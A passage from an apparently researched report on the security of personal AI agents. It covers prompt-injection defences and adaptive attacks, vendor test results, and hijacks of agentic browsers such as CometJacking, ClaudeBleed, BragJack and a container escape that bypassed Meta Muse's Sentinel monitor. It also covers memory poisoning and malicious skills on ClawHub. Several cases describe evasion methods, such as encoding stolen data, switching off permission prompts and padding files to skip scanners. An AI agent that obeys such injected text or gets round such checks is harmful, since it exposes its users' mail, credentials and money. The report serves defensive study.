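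A third approach puts a classifier between the web and the agent and blocks anything that looks like an attack. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) ran a leading detector on AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents handle mail, banking and travel. The detector stopped every attack, but GPT-4o completed only 7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 69% without the detector. When the detector flagged a message or page, the agent had to stop, even if only one sentence was suspicious.

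Das and colleagues instead remove the suspicious words and let the agent continue. A small model identifies the tokens that belong to instructions addressed to an AI system, and the harness deletes them. The researchers chose a model too simple to follow instructions, which reduces the risk that an attacker could hijack the filter. On AgentDojo, the defence cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 34.7% to 3.5%, and the agent completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks.

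The method deliberately keeps instructions meant for people. One training example is an email that contains both a request to pay money into the sender's bank account and a command for the reader's email assistant. The filter learns to remove the command and keep the request. If it removed payment requests too, the agent could never pay an invoice. But the filter would also let through a false account number, or the prize draw in the AgentBait survey.

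The AgentBait researchers built a different check, which compares the page and the agent's planned action with the user's goal before the agent proceeds. The check cut the success of their attacks by up to 78.1% on average and made the agents 7.7% slower.

All these results come from attacks that weren't designed for the particular defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks adapted to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its maker's rules). Attackers' originally reported success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

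The researchers' automated attacks refine hostile text over repeated rounds. In each round, a program tries several versions of the text, scores how close each came to succeeding and uses the best as the starting point for the next round. One attack uses a language model to suggest the changes, and another also trains that model on the scores so that its suggestions improve. The researchers also used an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

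AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The automated search raised the success rate to more than 95% against both. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One successful text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the model carries out the attacker's task as part of fulfilling that request.

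The defences based on training did little better, and the researchers concluded that none of the 12 was robust. The group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from within the industry.

The study by Nasr and colleagues doesn't show how much effort a real attack would take. The researchers gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all. Some of their methods also used information that a stranger would not have, such as the model's internal calculations. A criminal has little reason to make an attack that costs more than it brings in, so a defence that raises the cost can be useful even if it isn't robust.

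An attacker can get some of the feedback he needs by running his own copy of the victim's agent. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates this preparation. It first monitors an agent doing a harmless task and ranks the parts of each page by how much they matter to the agent and how easily an attacker could use them. It then generates hostile text for the highest-ranked part and runs the task again. If the attack fails, it uses the record of that run to try different wording or another part of the page.

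The system found 44 attacks across four web applications, working towards ten attacker goals. Three of them crossed from one application to another. The count depends on how long the system searched and is not a success rate. The finished attacks required only an ordinary user's ability to post content. A defender can use the system to find weaknesses before release.

### What the makers report for newer models

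The large AI companies now include adaptive attacks in some of their own tests. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment it tested. Of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with Anthropic's improved safeguards. The safeguards cut the success rate against the older Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 2.0%, a larger reduction than switching to Opus 4.5 without them.

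How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is operating. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, the document in which the company describes its safety tests of the model. One attack failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code under tight constraints, but when the model operated a screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

By July, the figures for Anthropic's models had fallen a long way. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic says the model's largest gains in agent safety over its predecessor were against prompt injection. This is an excellent result, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still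 be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because attackers will also try methods that nobody has tested.

Gray Swan, a security firm, runs a broader test that allows comparisons between companies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. The differences are large enough that the choice of model matters to a user, although the comparison comes from Anthropic, whose models did best.

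OpenAI's own tests use different attacks, so their results aren't comparable with Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers the system card OpenAI updated on 3 August. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the maker's instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI generated them with GPT-Red, a model trained to find such attacks. Indirect attacks, hidden in emails, web pages or files, are the kind that matters for a personal agent. They succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, about 75 times the direct rate, and against Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, 2.94% of the time.

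OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it has since released, resists jailbreaks much better than Sol. That is encouraging but only indirectly relevant, because a jailbreak comes from the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to Anthropic's browser result.

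Google's models did poorly in an earlier round of Gray Swan's test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Those models are several generations old, so the figure should not be used to judge the agent Google now builds into Chrome.

### Why a small rate adds up

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an agent that reads all of someone's mail may meet hostile text many times. If each encounter succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an agent resists all of n encounters is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

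1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attack has an independent 1% chance of taking control of the agent, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but it returns to 63% after 1,000 attacks. A tenfold cut in the success rate therefore means the user can encounter about ten times as many attacks before reaching the same level of risk.

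Published figures show that real attempts are not independent. The next table compares the rate the formula predicts for several attempts, based on the rate for one, with the rate testers measured. The Opus 4.6 figures are for operating a screen without additional safeguards, and the others come from Gray Swan's tests.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
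| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, probably because an average success rate hides differences between situations. Suppose half of all users have agents that fall for 2% of attacks, and the other half have agents that fall for none. The average is 1%, but after 100 encounters only 43% of users have suffered a successful attack, because the second half never will. Similarly, if one attack fails in a test scenario, repeated attempts will often fail for the same reason.

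Other kinds of dependence make things worse for users. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. For example, the fourth version of Guardio's fake pet shop fooled Comet. Many people also use the same model, so a text that works on one person's agent will probably work on many others before the maker can respond. The formula gives only the risk to one user, not the chance that thousands of users lose something on the same day.

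The formula also needs a value for n, the number of hostile texts an agent meets. That number is unknown for most people and may currently be close to zero.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen significant adoption of prompt injection by attackers. By March 2026, it was describing attacks that people had developed against ChatGPT, most of which tried to get the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to someone else. OpenAI said most of the attempts it knew of failed because the model refused.

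A company can only count the attacks it notices. The attack in the running example would leave a sent message and a satisfied user, so it might never appear in OpenAI's statistics. But people tend to complain when their money is stolen, so a large wave of successful thefts would be hard to miss.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks that go well beyond what anyone has confirmed in real crime. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* describes attacks on ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome that began with emails, social posts, calendar invitations or web pages. The attacks moved between services where the user had signed in and reached mail, files and accounts. The research did not confirm widespread exploitation. PointGuard AI sells security products for AI systems, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, but reporting this limit runs against its interest.

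The low number of known cases may reflect how few people have given agents access to anything valuable. Criminals already make good money by deceiving people directly. The methods for attacking agents are already public, and the incentive to use them will grow if agents come to handle a large share of payments and mail.

### Will better models be enough?

OpenAI has called prompt injection an open challenge for agent security, and The Decoder reports that the company conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call defences inside the model an arms race. The way these defences work supports this view, because training a model to prefer its user's instructions doesn't guarantee that it will do so for every text someone might write.

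Successful attacks can become rare even if the problem is never solved, which is a reason for optimism. On Gray Swan's test, the chance of a successful attack in 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor. Employers already accept a similar risk with people, who sometimes fall for fraud but are still allowed to answer the telephone. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human would, although it adds that using such a model won't always be feasible or affordable.

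The attack success rate that users can tolerate depends on what an attacker can gain from one success. One success in a thousand attempts is tolerable if the agent only reads train timetables, but not if it can empty a bank account, because then sending a thousand emails is worthwhile for the attacker.

Missing context will limit better models too. OpenAI argues that recognising a well-made injection has become the same problem as recognising a lie, and that the model often has to do it without the necessary context. A better model might think to compare the account number on the plumber's invoice with the one on an earlier invoice, but it can't do this if there is no earlier invoice.

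OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to spot liars but expects some to succeed, so a separate system limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends the same approach for agents, with limits that still hold after the model has been deceived.

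## How can the agent be broken into without deceiving the model?

A limit on refunds works only if the software that enforces it works. A personal agent depends on a lot of software besides its model, including a browser, a harness, and the programs that store credentials and keep notes about the user. Programmers make mistakes in all of these. An attacker who finds a mistake may get everything the agent can reach, even if the model would have recognised any trick in an email.

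### Protective software that weakened security

Antivirus products that inspect web traffic are an older example of software that stands between a person and the network. Browsers use a protocol called TLS to encrypt their connections to most websites. To make sure it has reached a bank's real website, for example, the browser checks a certificate that ties an encryption key to the site's address. It accepts the certificate only if an authority on its list of trusted authorities has signed it.

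The encryption that keeps out eavesdroppers also prevents an antivirus program from checking the page for malware. Some of these programs therefore add their own certificate authority to the list the browser trusts. When the person visits the bank, the browser connects to the antivirus program instead, and the program opens a second connection to the bank and reads everything that passes between them. The program signs a new certificate for the bank's address, which the browser accepts because the program's authority is on its list. The browser can no longer check the bank's real certificate, so the person depends on the antivirus program to check it properly.

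*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how common interception was and how it affected security. A browser tells each website its name and version, and it opens an encrypted connection by listing the encryption methods it supports. If the browser is named as Firefox but the list is one that Firefox could not have produced, another program has intercepted the connection. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016.

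| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare's network, United States | 10.9% | 54% |

The Cloudflare rate is the least certain, because many automated programs give a false browser name. The researchers first got 31%, then excluded the traffic most likely to be mislabeled. Interception helped some people with old browsers, but these gains were small compared with the damage.

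The researchers also tested 20 security programs for personal computers and found that 18 made connections less secure and half introduced severe vulnerabilities. Two programs that parents used to restrict their children's browsing, CYBERsitter and PC Pandora, did not check certificates at all, so anyone who controlled a café's Wi-Fi could have posed as the bank to a computer running either one. Of the 12 devices tested that companies use to inspect a whole office's traffic, 11 exposed connections to known attacks in their default settings.

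These products are a decade old, so the results are weak evidence about current antivirus software. They also don't show that interception has to weaken security, because Avast's Windows program and the newer of two Bullguard versions did well by copying the browser's list of encryption methods. Many of the others used encryption code that was years out of date.

The best-known case is Superfish, an advertising program that came preinstalled on some Lenovo laptops. It intercepted encrypted traffic to insert advertisements and used the same signing key on every computer, so anyone who extracted the key from one laptop could impersonate websites to all the others. Superfish was one of two advertising programs whose flaws became public in February 2015, according to TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*. Later that year, the German journalist Hanno Böck examined three popular antivirus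 suites and found that they all lowered security too.

Unlike Superfish, which served advertisers, the antivirus makers were trying to protect their customers. They still made them less safe, because their products had to be able to read everything they inspected and took over checks that browser makers did better. A personal agent is in a similar position, but it also holds the user's logins and can act on what it reads, so a mistake in its code can do the user more harm.

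### Who is allowed to command the agent

Some part of an agent has to pass the user's request to the model. If that part accepts requests from the wrong source, the model can do exactly what it is asked and still carry out an attacker's request. Researchers found this kind of flaw in several browser agents in 2025 and 2026.

In Perplexity's Comet browser, a web link can start a conversation with the assistant by including a question in the address. LayerX, a browser security firm, found that Comet treated this text as the user's own request, whoever had written the link. In the attack, known as CometJacking, the attacker only had to get the user to open a link (Gispan, 2025, *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*). The attacker used the link's text to instruct the assistant to collect information from its memory or from connected services such as Gmail, and to send it to the attacker's server. Comet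 had a check against sending out sensitive data, but the researchers evaded it by having the assistant encode the data first.

This attack overlaps with prompt injection, because the model did follow an attacker's text. But the browser failed first, by putting that text where the user's request belongs. Training a model to rank its user above web pages won't help if the software around it presents an attacker's text as the user's request. LayerX reported the flaw in August 2025. Perplexity initially offered no fix and marked the report "Not Applicable" because it could not identify any security impact.

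LayerX disclosed a different flaw, ClaudeBleed, on 7 May 2026. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension accepted instructions from any script running under the claude.ai origin, according to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*. Another browser extension can insert a script into the page, and the origin doesn't show who wrote it, so the attacker needed the user to install a second extension. LayerX built one that declared no permissions but could make Claude find a file labelled "Top Secret" in Google Drive, share it with an outside address and then delete the evidence.

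Anthropic had released a patch the day before, which made the extension ask permission for sensitive actions. LayerX got round it within three hours by forcing the extension into its "Act without asking" mode. Permission prompts were a weak fix if an attacker's script could turn them off.

In September 2026, the firm Forever Security published BragJack, a set of similar attacks on Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each product has a component inside the browser that can, for example, take screenshots or operate pages. The component accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com. Extensions aren't supposed to control the browser, but they can change web pages, so Forever Security's extension changed the trusted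 page and sent commands from it. The extension needed two common permissions, one to change pages, which ad blockers also use, and one to change network traffic.

The extension could direct the agent's actions in four of the five products. In Chrome it could not, but it could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone. The researchers considered Comet the worst case because its agent had such broad powers. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed Edge on 2 July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no entry in the public register of vulnerabilities and rest on Forever Security's own account.

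BragJack seems less alarming because a malicious extension that can alter every page the user opens can already read their webmail without an agent. The agent mainly adds access to things outside web pages, such as files and the camera. ClaudeBleed is more worrying because an extension that had asked for no permissions could use Claude's access to the user's mail and documents. This resembles Hardy's confused deputy problem, although here the deputy misidentified who was giving the orders.

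Both attacks require the user to install something hostile first, while CometJacking required only a click. All the published evidence for the three attacks comes from researchers' demonstrations, and according to The Hacker News, nobody had seen the BragJack attacks used against real victims.

### Breaking into the machine: Meta Muse

The most complete break-in so far involved Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. The case is useful because Meta had prepared for a hijacked agent. Muse's team said at launch that they had designed it to limit the harm that attacks on the agent could do.

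Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer on a shared server. The agent runs inside a container, a closed-off area with limited access to the rest of the virtual machine. Muse keeps passwords in an encrypted store outside the container and gives the agent substitute tokens, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). A monitor called Sentinel checks whatever the agent sends out and is supposed to ask the user before anything risky leaves.

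On 20 November, the security firm NebuSec published an attack that got through all of this from a single web page. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) and TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describe its steps.

1. The researchers made a malicious web page and got Muse to export it as a document. Muse uses Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, for jobs such as making PDFs. A bug in Chromium let the page run the researchers' own code inside the container.
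2. The code sent the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. Sentinel should have stopped this or asked the user, but it misclassified the requests and let them through without a prompt. The researchers could also alter the conversations and memories.
3. The researchers then used a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to escape from the container. This gave them root access, which means full control, over the user's virtual machine. They could now reach the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel itself.

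The first step did not require deceiving the model. A person might ask for a PDF of an online invoice, and even a model that resisted every prompt injection could export the page, because that is a normal task. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ больше нельзя верить*, reports that the kernel attacks used in the last step, which NebuSec developed with an automated tool, succeeded more than 99.9% of the time in its tests.

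NebuSec said that each of Muse's controls worked as designed. That seems generous, since Sentinel let private conversations out without asking. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) points out that Sentinel was also weak because it ran on the same virtual machine as the agent. A container shares its kernel with the rest of the machine, so one kernel flaw exposed both the passwords and the monitor that was supposed to check outgoing data. KIberblick suggests that a monitor outside the machine would be harder to bypass.

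The researchers did not get from that one virtual machine to the server underneath or to any other user's machine. NebuSec says Meta patched all the flaws before publication, but The Hacker News reports that Meta has not publicly confirmed this. Nobody has reported that criminals used the flaws, but this is only moderately reassuring because NebuSec doesn't say in its write-up whether anyone accessed user data before the patches.

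The boundary between users held in this case, but it can be attacked too. According to UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*, summarising 404 Media's reporting, Meta's engineers found several vulnerabilities a few weeks before the launch, including ways to break out of the virtual machine. At least one could have given an ordinary Muse user access to confidential databases inside Meta. The teams worked nights and weekends to fix them. An anonymous source at Meta called the result hasty and said many leading engineers considered a major breach inevitable, though one source is weak evidence of what many engineers believe. An escape from the virtual machine would be far more serious than NebuSec's attack because it could also affect other people's agents.

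Other flaws in Muse were much simpler. When users shared a conversation, Muse put the conversation's title into a web address that anyone could find in public records of internet names, without running any code or writing to the model. This exposed thousands of shared conversations, according to Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026), and Meta suspended the feature.

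Muse's Mac app had a flaw that attackers could use only if they already had access to the computer, for example through malware. They could change a hidden setting so that the app sent the user's voice commands to them instead of to Meta, along with a token that gave access to the agent. TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* quotes Patrick Wardle, who found the flaw, as saying that an attacker could use the assistant to steal data instead of writing elaborate malware. If the user had connected Muse to their mail, the attacker could ask Muse for the messages. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, Meta considered the flaw low risk and has since fixed it.

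Meta pays researchers to look for flaws in Muse and has published some of the results. By early November it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. A company that paid nothing would probably have a shorter list, so the length of this one doesn't show that Muse is worse than its competitors.

### What stays behind after the attack

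The second step of the Muse attack let the researchers change the agent's memory, which could harm the user long after the break-in. A language model retains nothing between tasks, so the harness stores notes and past conversations and adds some of them to the model's input when they seem relevant. The model has no independent memory to check them against.

Suppose an attacker changes the plumber's account number in the agent's notes. A month later, a false invoice arrives with the new number. A careful agent compares the invoice with its notes, finds that the numbers match and pays. If the real plumber sends an invoice, the agent may flag it as suspicious. The agent's best check now works against the user, and the false invoice doesn't need to contain any instructions.

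Altering an agent's stored text once can also give an attacker many chances to cause harm. Suppose, for illustration, that an altered note has a 5% chance of causing a harmful action each time the agent uses it. After 50 independent tasks that use the note, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. NebuSec's demonstration showed that an outsider could alter Muse's memory, but not how often a false memory would mislead it.

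Browsing history can carry an attack in the same way if the agent uses it to work out what the person wants. An attacker with access to the history could add visits to a fraudulent shop, which the agent might then treat as one the person already knew. Even without a break-in, a site's owner can put text in the history by choosing the titles and addresses of the pages the person visits.

Patching the original flaw doesn't undo any of these changes. The provider has to find the altered entries or restore an older copy, and both require a record of when each entry changed and what changed it. The user could delete the agent's entire memory, but would also lose the preferences that made the agent useful. Altered conversations are a further problem because the user would look there to check what they had asked for.

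### Control panels open to the internet

People who run an agent such as OpenClaw themselves avoid some of these risks but must secure the machine themselves. A self-hosted agent usually has a control panel, a web page where the owner can read conversations, change settings and give the agent tasks. If the panel accepts connections only from the same computer, strangers can't reach it. But owners who want to use the panel from a phone, or who run the agent on a rented server, may open it to the internet.

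If an agent's control panel is open to the internet without a working password check, a stranger can control the agent as its owner would. The agent treats whatever they type as a genuine request from the owner, so they don't need a prompt injection. They may also find passwords and access keys in the settings, or install a malicious skill. Keeping the address private is little protection, since attackers can scan the whole internet for machines that respond like a known control panel.

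A password check can also fail without the owner noticing. Some programs skip the check for requests from the same computer, on the assumption that only the owner could make them. If the owner puts a proxy (a program that receives outside requests and passes them on) on that computer, every request from the internet appears to come from the same computer and skips the check. The panel still works normally for the owner.

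Meta made a similar mistake while testing Muse. Its authentication check relied on a label that a local proxy added to requests. After Meta moved the system and added a second proxy, outside requests could carry the same label. A researcher used this to reach conversations and access tokens on Meta staff's test machines, eWEEK reports. Meta paid $300,000 for the finding, shut down the service and stopped trusting local requests by default. This happened about four months before Muse launched, so it did not affect customers.

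Researchers found in November 2025 that the Comet browser also contained a programming interface that gave system-level access without the user's explicit permission. AI Central says Perplexity disabled it after the researchers published their findings.

If a company with Meta's resources can make this mistake, so can a hobbyist setting up an agent over a weekend. Meta could also fix Muse on its own servers for every user at once, while each owner of a self-hosted agent has to hear about a flaw and install the update. But an escape from Muse's virtual machines could expose many people's accounts, while an open control panel exposes one person's. For someone who doesn't want to maintain a server, the hosted agent is probably still safer most of the time.

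## Can malware pass through the agent to its user and to others?

A personal agent can bring malware onto a computer even if nobody has broken into the agent. The agent may run the malicious code itself or persuade its user to run it. It may also send hostile content to other people, whose own agents then read it.

A conventional malware scanner compares files with known malware, and some scanners also watch running programs for suspicious behaviour. Malware can get past them by each of these routes. If the agent runs the malware, the attack may begin with plain-text instructions to download a tool, and the download looks like the work of a program the user trusts. If the user runs it, they type a command and enter a password, as people do when they install legitimate software. A forwarded message may contain only words and a link, with no malware for the scanner to detect.

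### The malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw's users can extend the agent by installing skills, which are packages of instructions and code. Most users get them from ClawHub, a public registry. The main part of a skill is a text file in ordinary language, which the agent reads and follows when a task calls for it.

In late January 2026, criminals began publishing skills on ClawHub that posed as useful tools. Suppose someone installs one so that their agent can summarise videos. The documentation looks professional, but it lists another program as a prerequisite. On Windows, the program comes in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't open. On a Mac, the instructions lead to a command that fetches the program from the attackers' server.

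The security firm Koi audited every skill on the registry (Koi, 2026). An OpenClaw agent did part of the work, and a human researcher checked each finding. Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

Whether the agent took part depended on the model. Trend Micro, another security firm, tried one of these skills with two models. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, OpenClaw either installed the fake tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Trend Micro doesn't give the number of runs, and both models are now old, but the test shows how one skill can start the malware through either the agent or the user.

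The user still had chances to stop the malware, because it displayed a fake dialogue box asking for the Mac's password and needed permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users might already have given that permission. The password request may also seem more believable when the user's own assistant has just said that a tool is missing.

Six of the malicious skills Koi found did not belong to the main campaign, and three of those needed no extra download. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, with one hidden line that gave an attacker control of the computer whenever the agent ran a search. The third posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's credentials file.

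VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that no antivirus product flagged a skill called "Yahoo Finance", because the package contained almost no code and the harm lay in its setup instructions. But 16 products flagged the Mac program that those instructions led to. A scanner on the user's computer could have caught the malware when it arrived, if it recognised that version.

### Why the counts differ

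Researchers published several counts of malicious skills within weeks of each other, and the numbers look inconsistent until one checks what each researcher counted.

| Source | What it covered | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, 2 February | One publisher's skills | 314 |
| Koi, first audit | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 341 |
| OpenSourceMalware, 3 February | Skills from seven publishers | 386 |
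| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 skills | 824 |
| Antiy | Every skill known to have appeared on ClawHub | At least 1,184 |

The 386 skills in OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) largely belong to the same campaign as Koi's 341, so adding the two totals would count many skills twice. Both investigations traced skills to the same server. OpenSourceMalware lists 28 near-identical copies of an "auto-updater" skill, and 26 of them also appear in Koi's list.

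The 386 figure is also less precise than it looks. OpenSourceMalware describes it as the size of a second wave, after an initial 28, but its table gives 386 as the total for all seven publishers. It also marks three of those publishers' skills as not malicious. Koi's figure is better for estimating how common the problem was, because Koi checked the whole registry at one time and found that 12% of the skills were malicious. By 16 February, the number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen to about 8% because ClawHub had grown even faster.

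*ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, gives a higher total, partly because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. Antiy attributes 677 packages to a single publisher account, to which VirusTotal had attributed 314.

None of these figures is a count of victims. That publisher's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, but some people may have downloaded a skill without running the extra program. Download counts can also be misleading. Before the campaign became public, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a demonstration backdoor and artificially inflated its popularity, which led many users to download it.

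### What ClawHub's scanning can detect

OpenSourceMalware found no sign that ClawHub had been scanning skills. After the findings, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would check every skill published on ClawHub, and O'Reilly became the project's security adviser.

ClawHub now packs each skill into a single file and calculates a fingerprint from its contents. If VirusTotal has already analysed a file with that fingerprint, it returns the earlier verdict. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the file to VirusTotal, whose Code Insight tool, built on Google's Gemini model, reads the skill's instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

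Code Insight improves on a signature check because it can flag a demand to download an unknown program even if the package contains no malware. But OpenClaw warns that the scan can miss harmful instructions in natural language and carefully written prompt injections. Like the scam filters described earlier, Code Insight has to read the attacker's text.

Scanning a skill can also miss malware hosted elsewhere. OpenSourceMalware found skills that sent users to a website posing as the official source of an OpenClaw tool. The attackers could change what the website offered without changing the skill, so a daily scan of the skill might return the same verdict as before.

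Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. Two delivered password-stealing malware by much the same method as the January campaign, and one of them had a "Pass" from ClawHub's automated audit until mid-May. Another included 22 megabytes of meaningless characters after its malicious instructions, because many scanners skip very large files. A different security firm had disclosed that skill in March, but it was still available two months later.

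The remaining two did not need to install malware. One posed as an adviser on banks and brokerages. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommend them through links that paid the publisher. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other led agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new token, an arrangement that Unit 42 considers a pump-and-dump scheme. A malware scanner is the wrong tool for both because biased recommendations and bad investments are not malicious files.

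Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so its five cases don't establish how often the scans fail. ClawHub deleted all five skills after the report, and on 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

### Harmless when listed

Daily scans are useful because a skill can change after people trust it. In July 2026, an attacker exploited this on skills.sh, a different registry, run by Vercel. The attacker copied the whole code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name.

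Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the copied skills were identical to the harmless originals when they appeared on the registry on 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious setup guide. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and directed the agent to the guide only if Paperclip was not yet installed or running. An agent that followed the guide downloaded and ran a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and access keys. Someone who read only the main file of each skill would not have seen the command that downloaded the program.

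The same attacker also put malware in two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity reported them and Vercel and Microsoft removed them within 12 hours. Skill registries are newer than code registries, which have had many years of attacks in which to develop such monitoring.

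TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported 1.7 million downloads in its headline. This is the sum of the install counts that skills.sh displayed for the whole family of copied skills. Zenity stresses that the installs do not represent unique users and that it does not know how many victims there were. Some of the installs happened before 11 July, when the skills were still harmless.

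The total of 1.7 million may count the same person several times, because the six skills were in one repository and referred to each other. Several of the individual counters were near 300,000, so the total could reflect about 300,000 installations of the full set. Even that could overstate the number of infections, since the malicious guide was relevant only to agents that had to set up Paperclip. The campaign was serious, but the total can't be used to estimate how many people lost their passwords.

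### Malware without a skill

An agent that browses can also reach malware without its user installing anything. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, demonstrated this on Microsoft Edge. SC Media reports that a malicious calendar invitation led Copilot, the browser's agent, to open a website that ran malware in the background. In another demonstration, an invitation let them take over a whole computer through Perplexity's Comet in about five seconds. At the time, Comet could write files to the computer, a flaw Perplexity has since fixed.

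The calendar invitation was not itself malware, so a scanner checking the user's mail could have let it through. The website would normally have had to attract a visitor, but here the agent opened it. SC Media doesn't explain how the malware got out of the web page in Edge, so this demonstration is weaker evidence than an attack with a published method.

Malicious code can do harm without being saved to the computer's disk. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes a hostile email that took effect when the user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise their latest messages. Claude's safeguards should block a plainly malicious script, but the researchers got Claude to load what looked like an ordinary code library. The library's code then ran within the user's signed-in sessions, copied their mail and shared their Google Drive files with the attacker. A scanner that checks files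 on the disk might not detect this code.

### One comment, every contact

Zenity also showed, in *Grand Theft Atlas*, how an agent could pass an attack on to its user's friends. Zenity planted a comment under a post on X and asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter mentioned there. The comment sent Atlas to Zenity's website, which presented a set of WhatsApp tasks as part of the sign-up. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was already signed in, and sent a message to every contact.

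The message asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*. A recipient who asked a similar agent to sign up could therefore have exposed their own contacts. Zenity showed one agent sending the lure, but doesn't report a second agent receiving it and sending it on.

The messages came from the real account, with WhatsApp's usual encryption, and contained no program. WhatsApp had no flaw for a scanner to detect. Recipients also had more reason to trust the messages than an email from a stranger.

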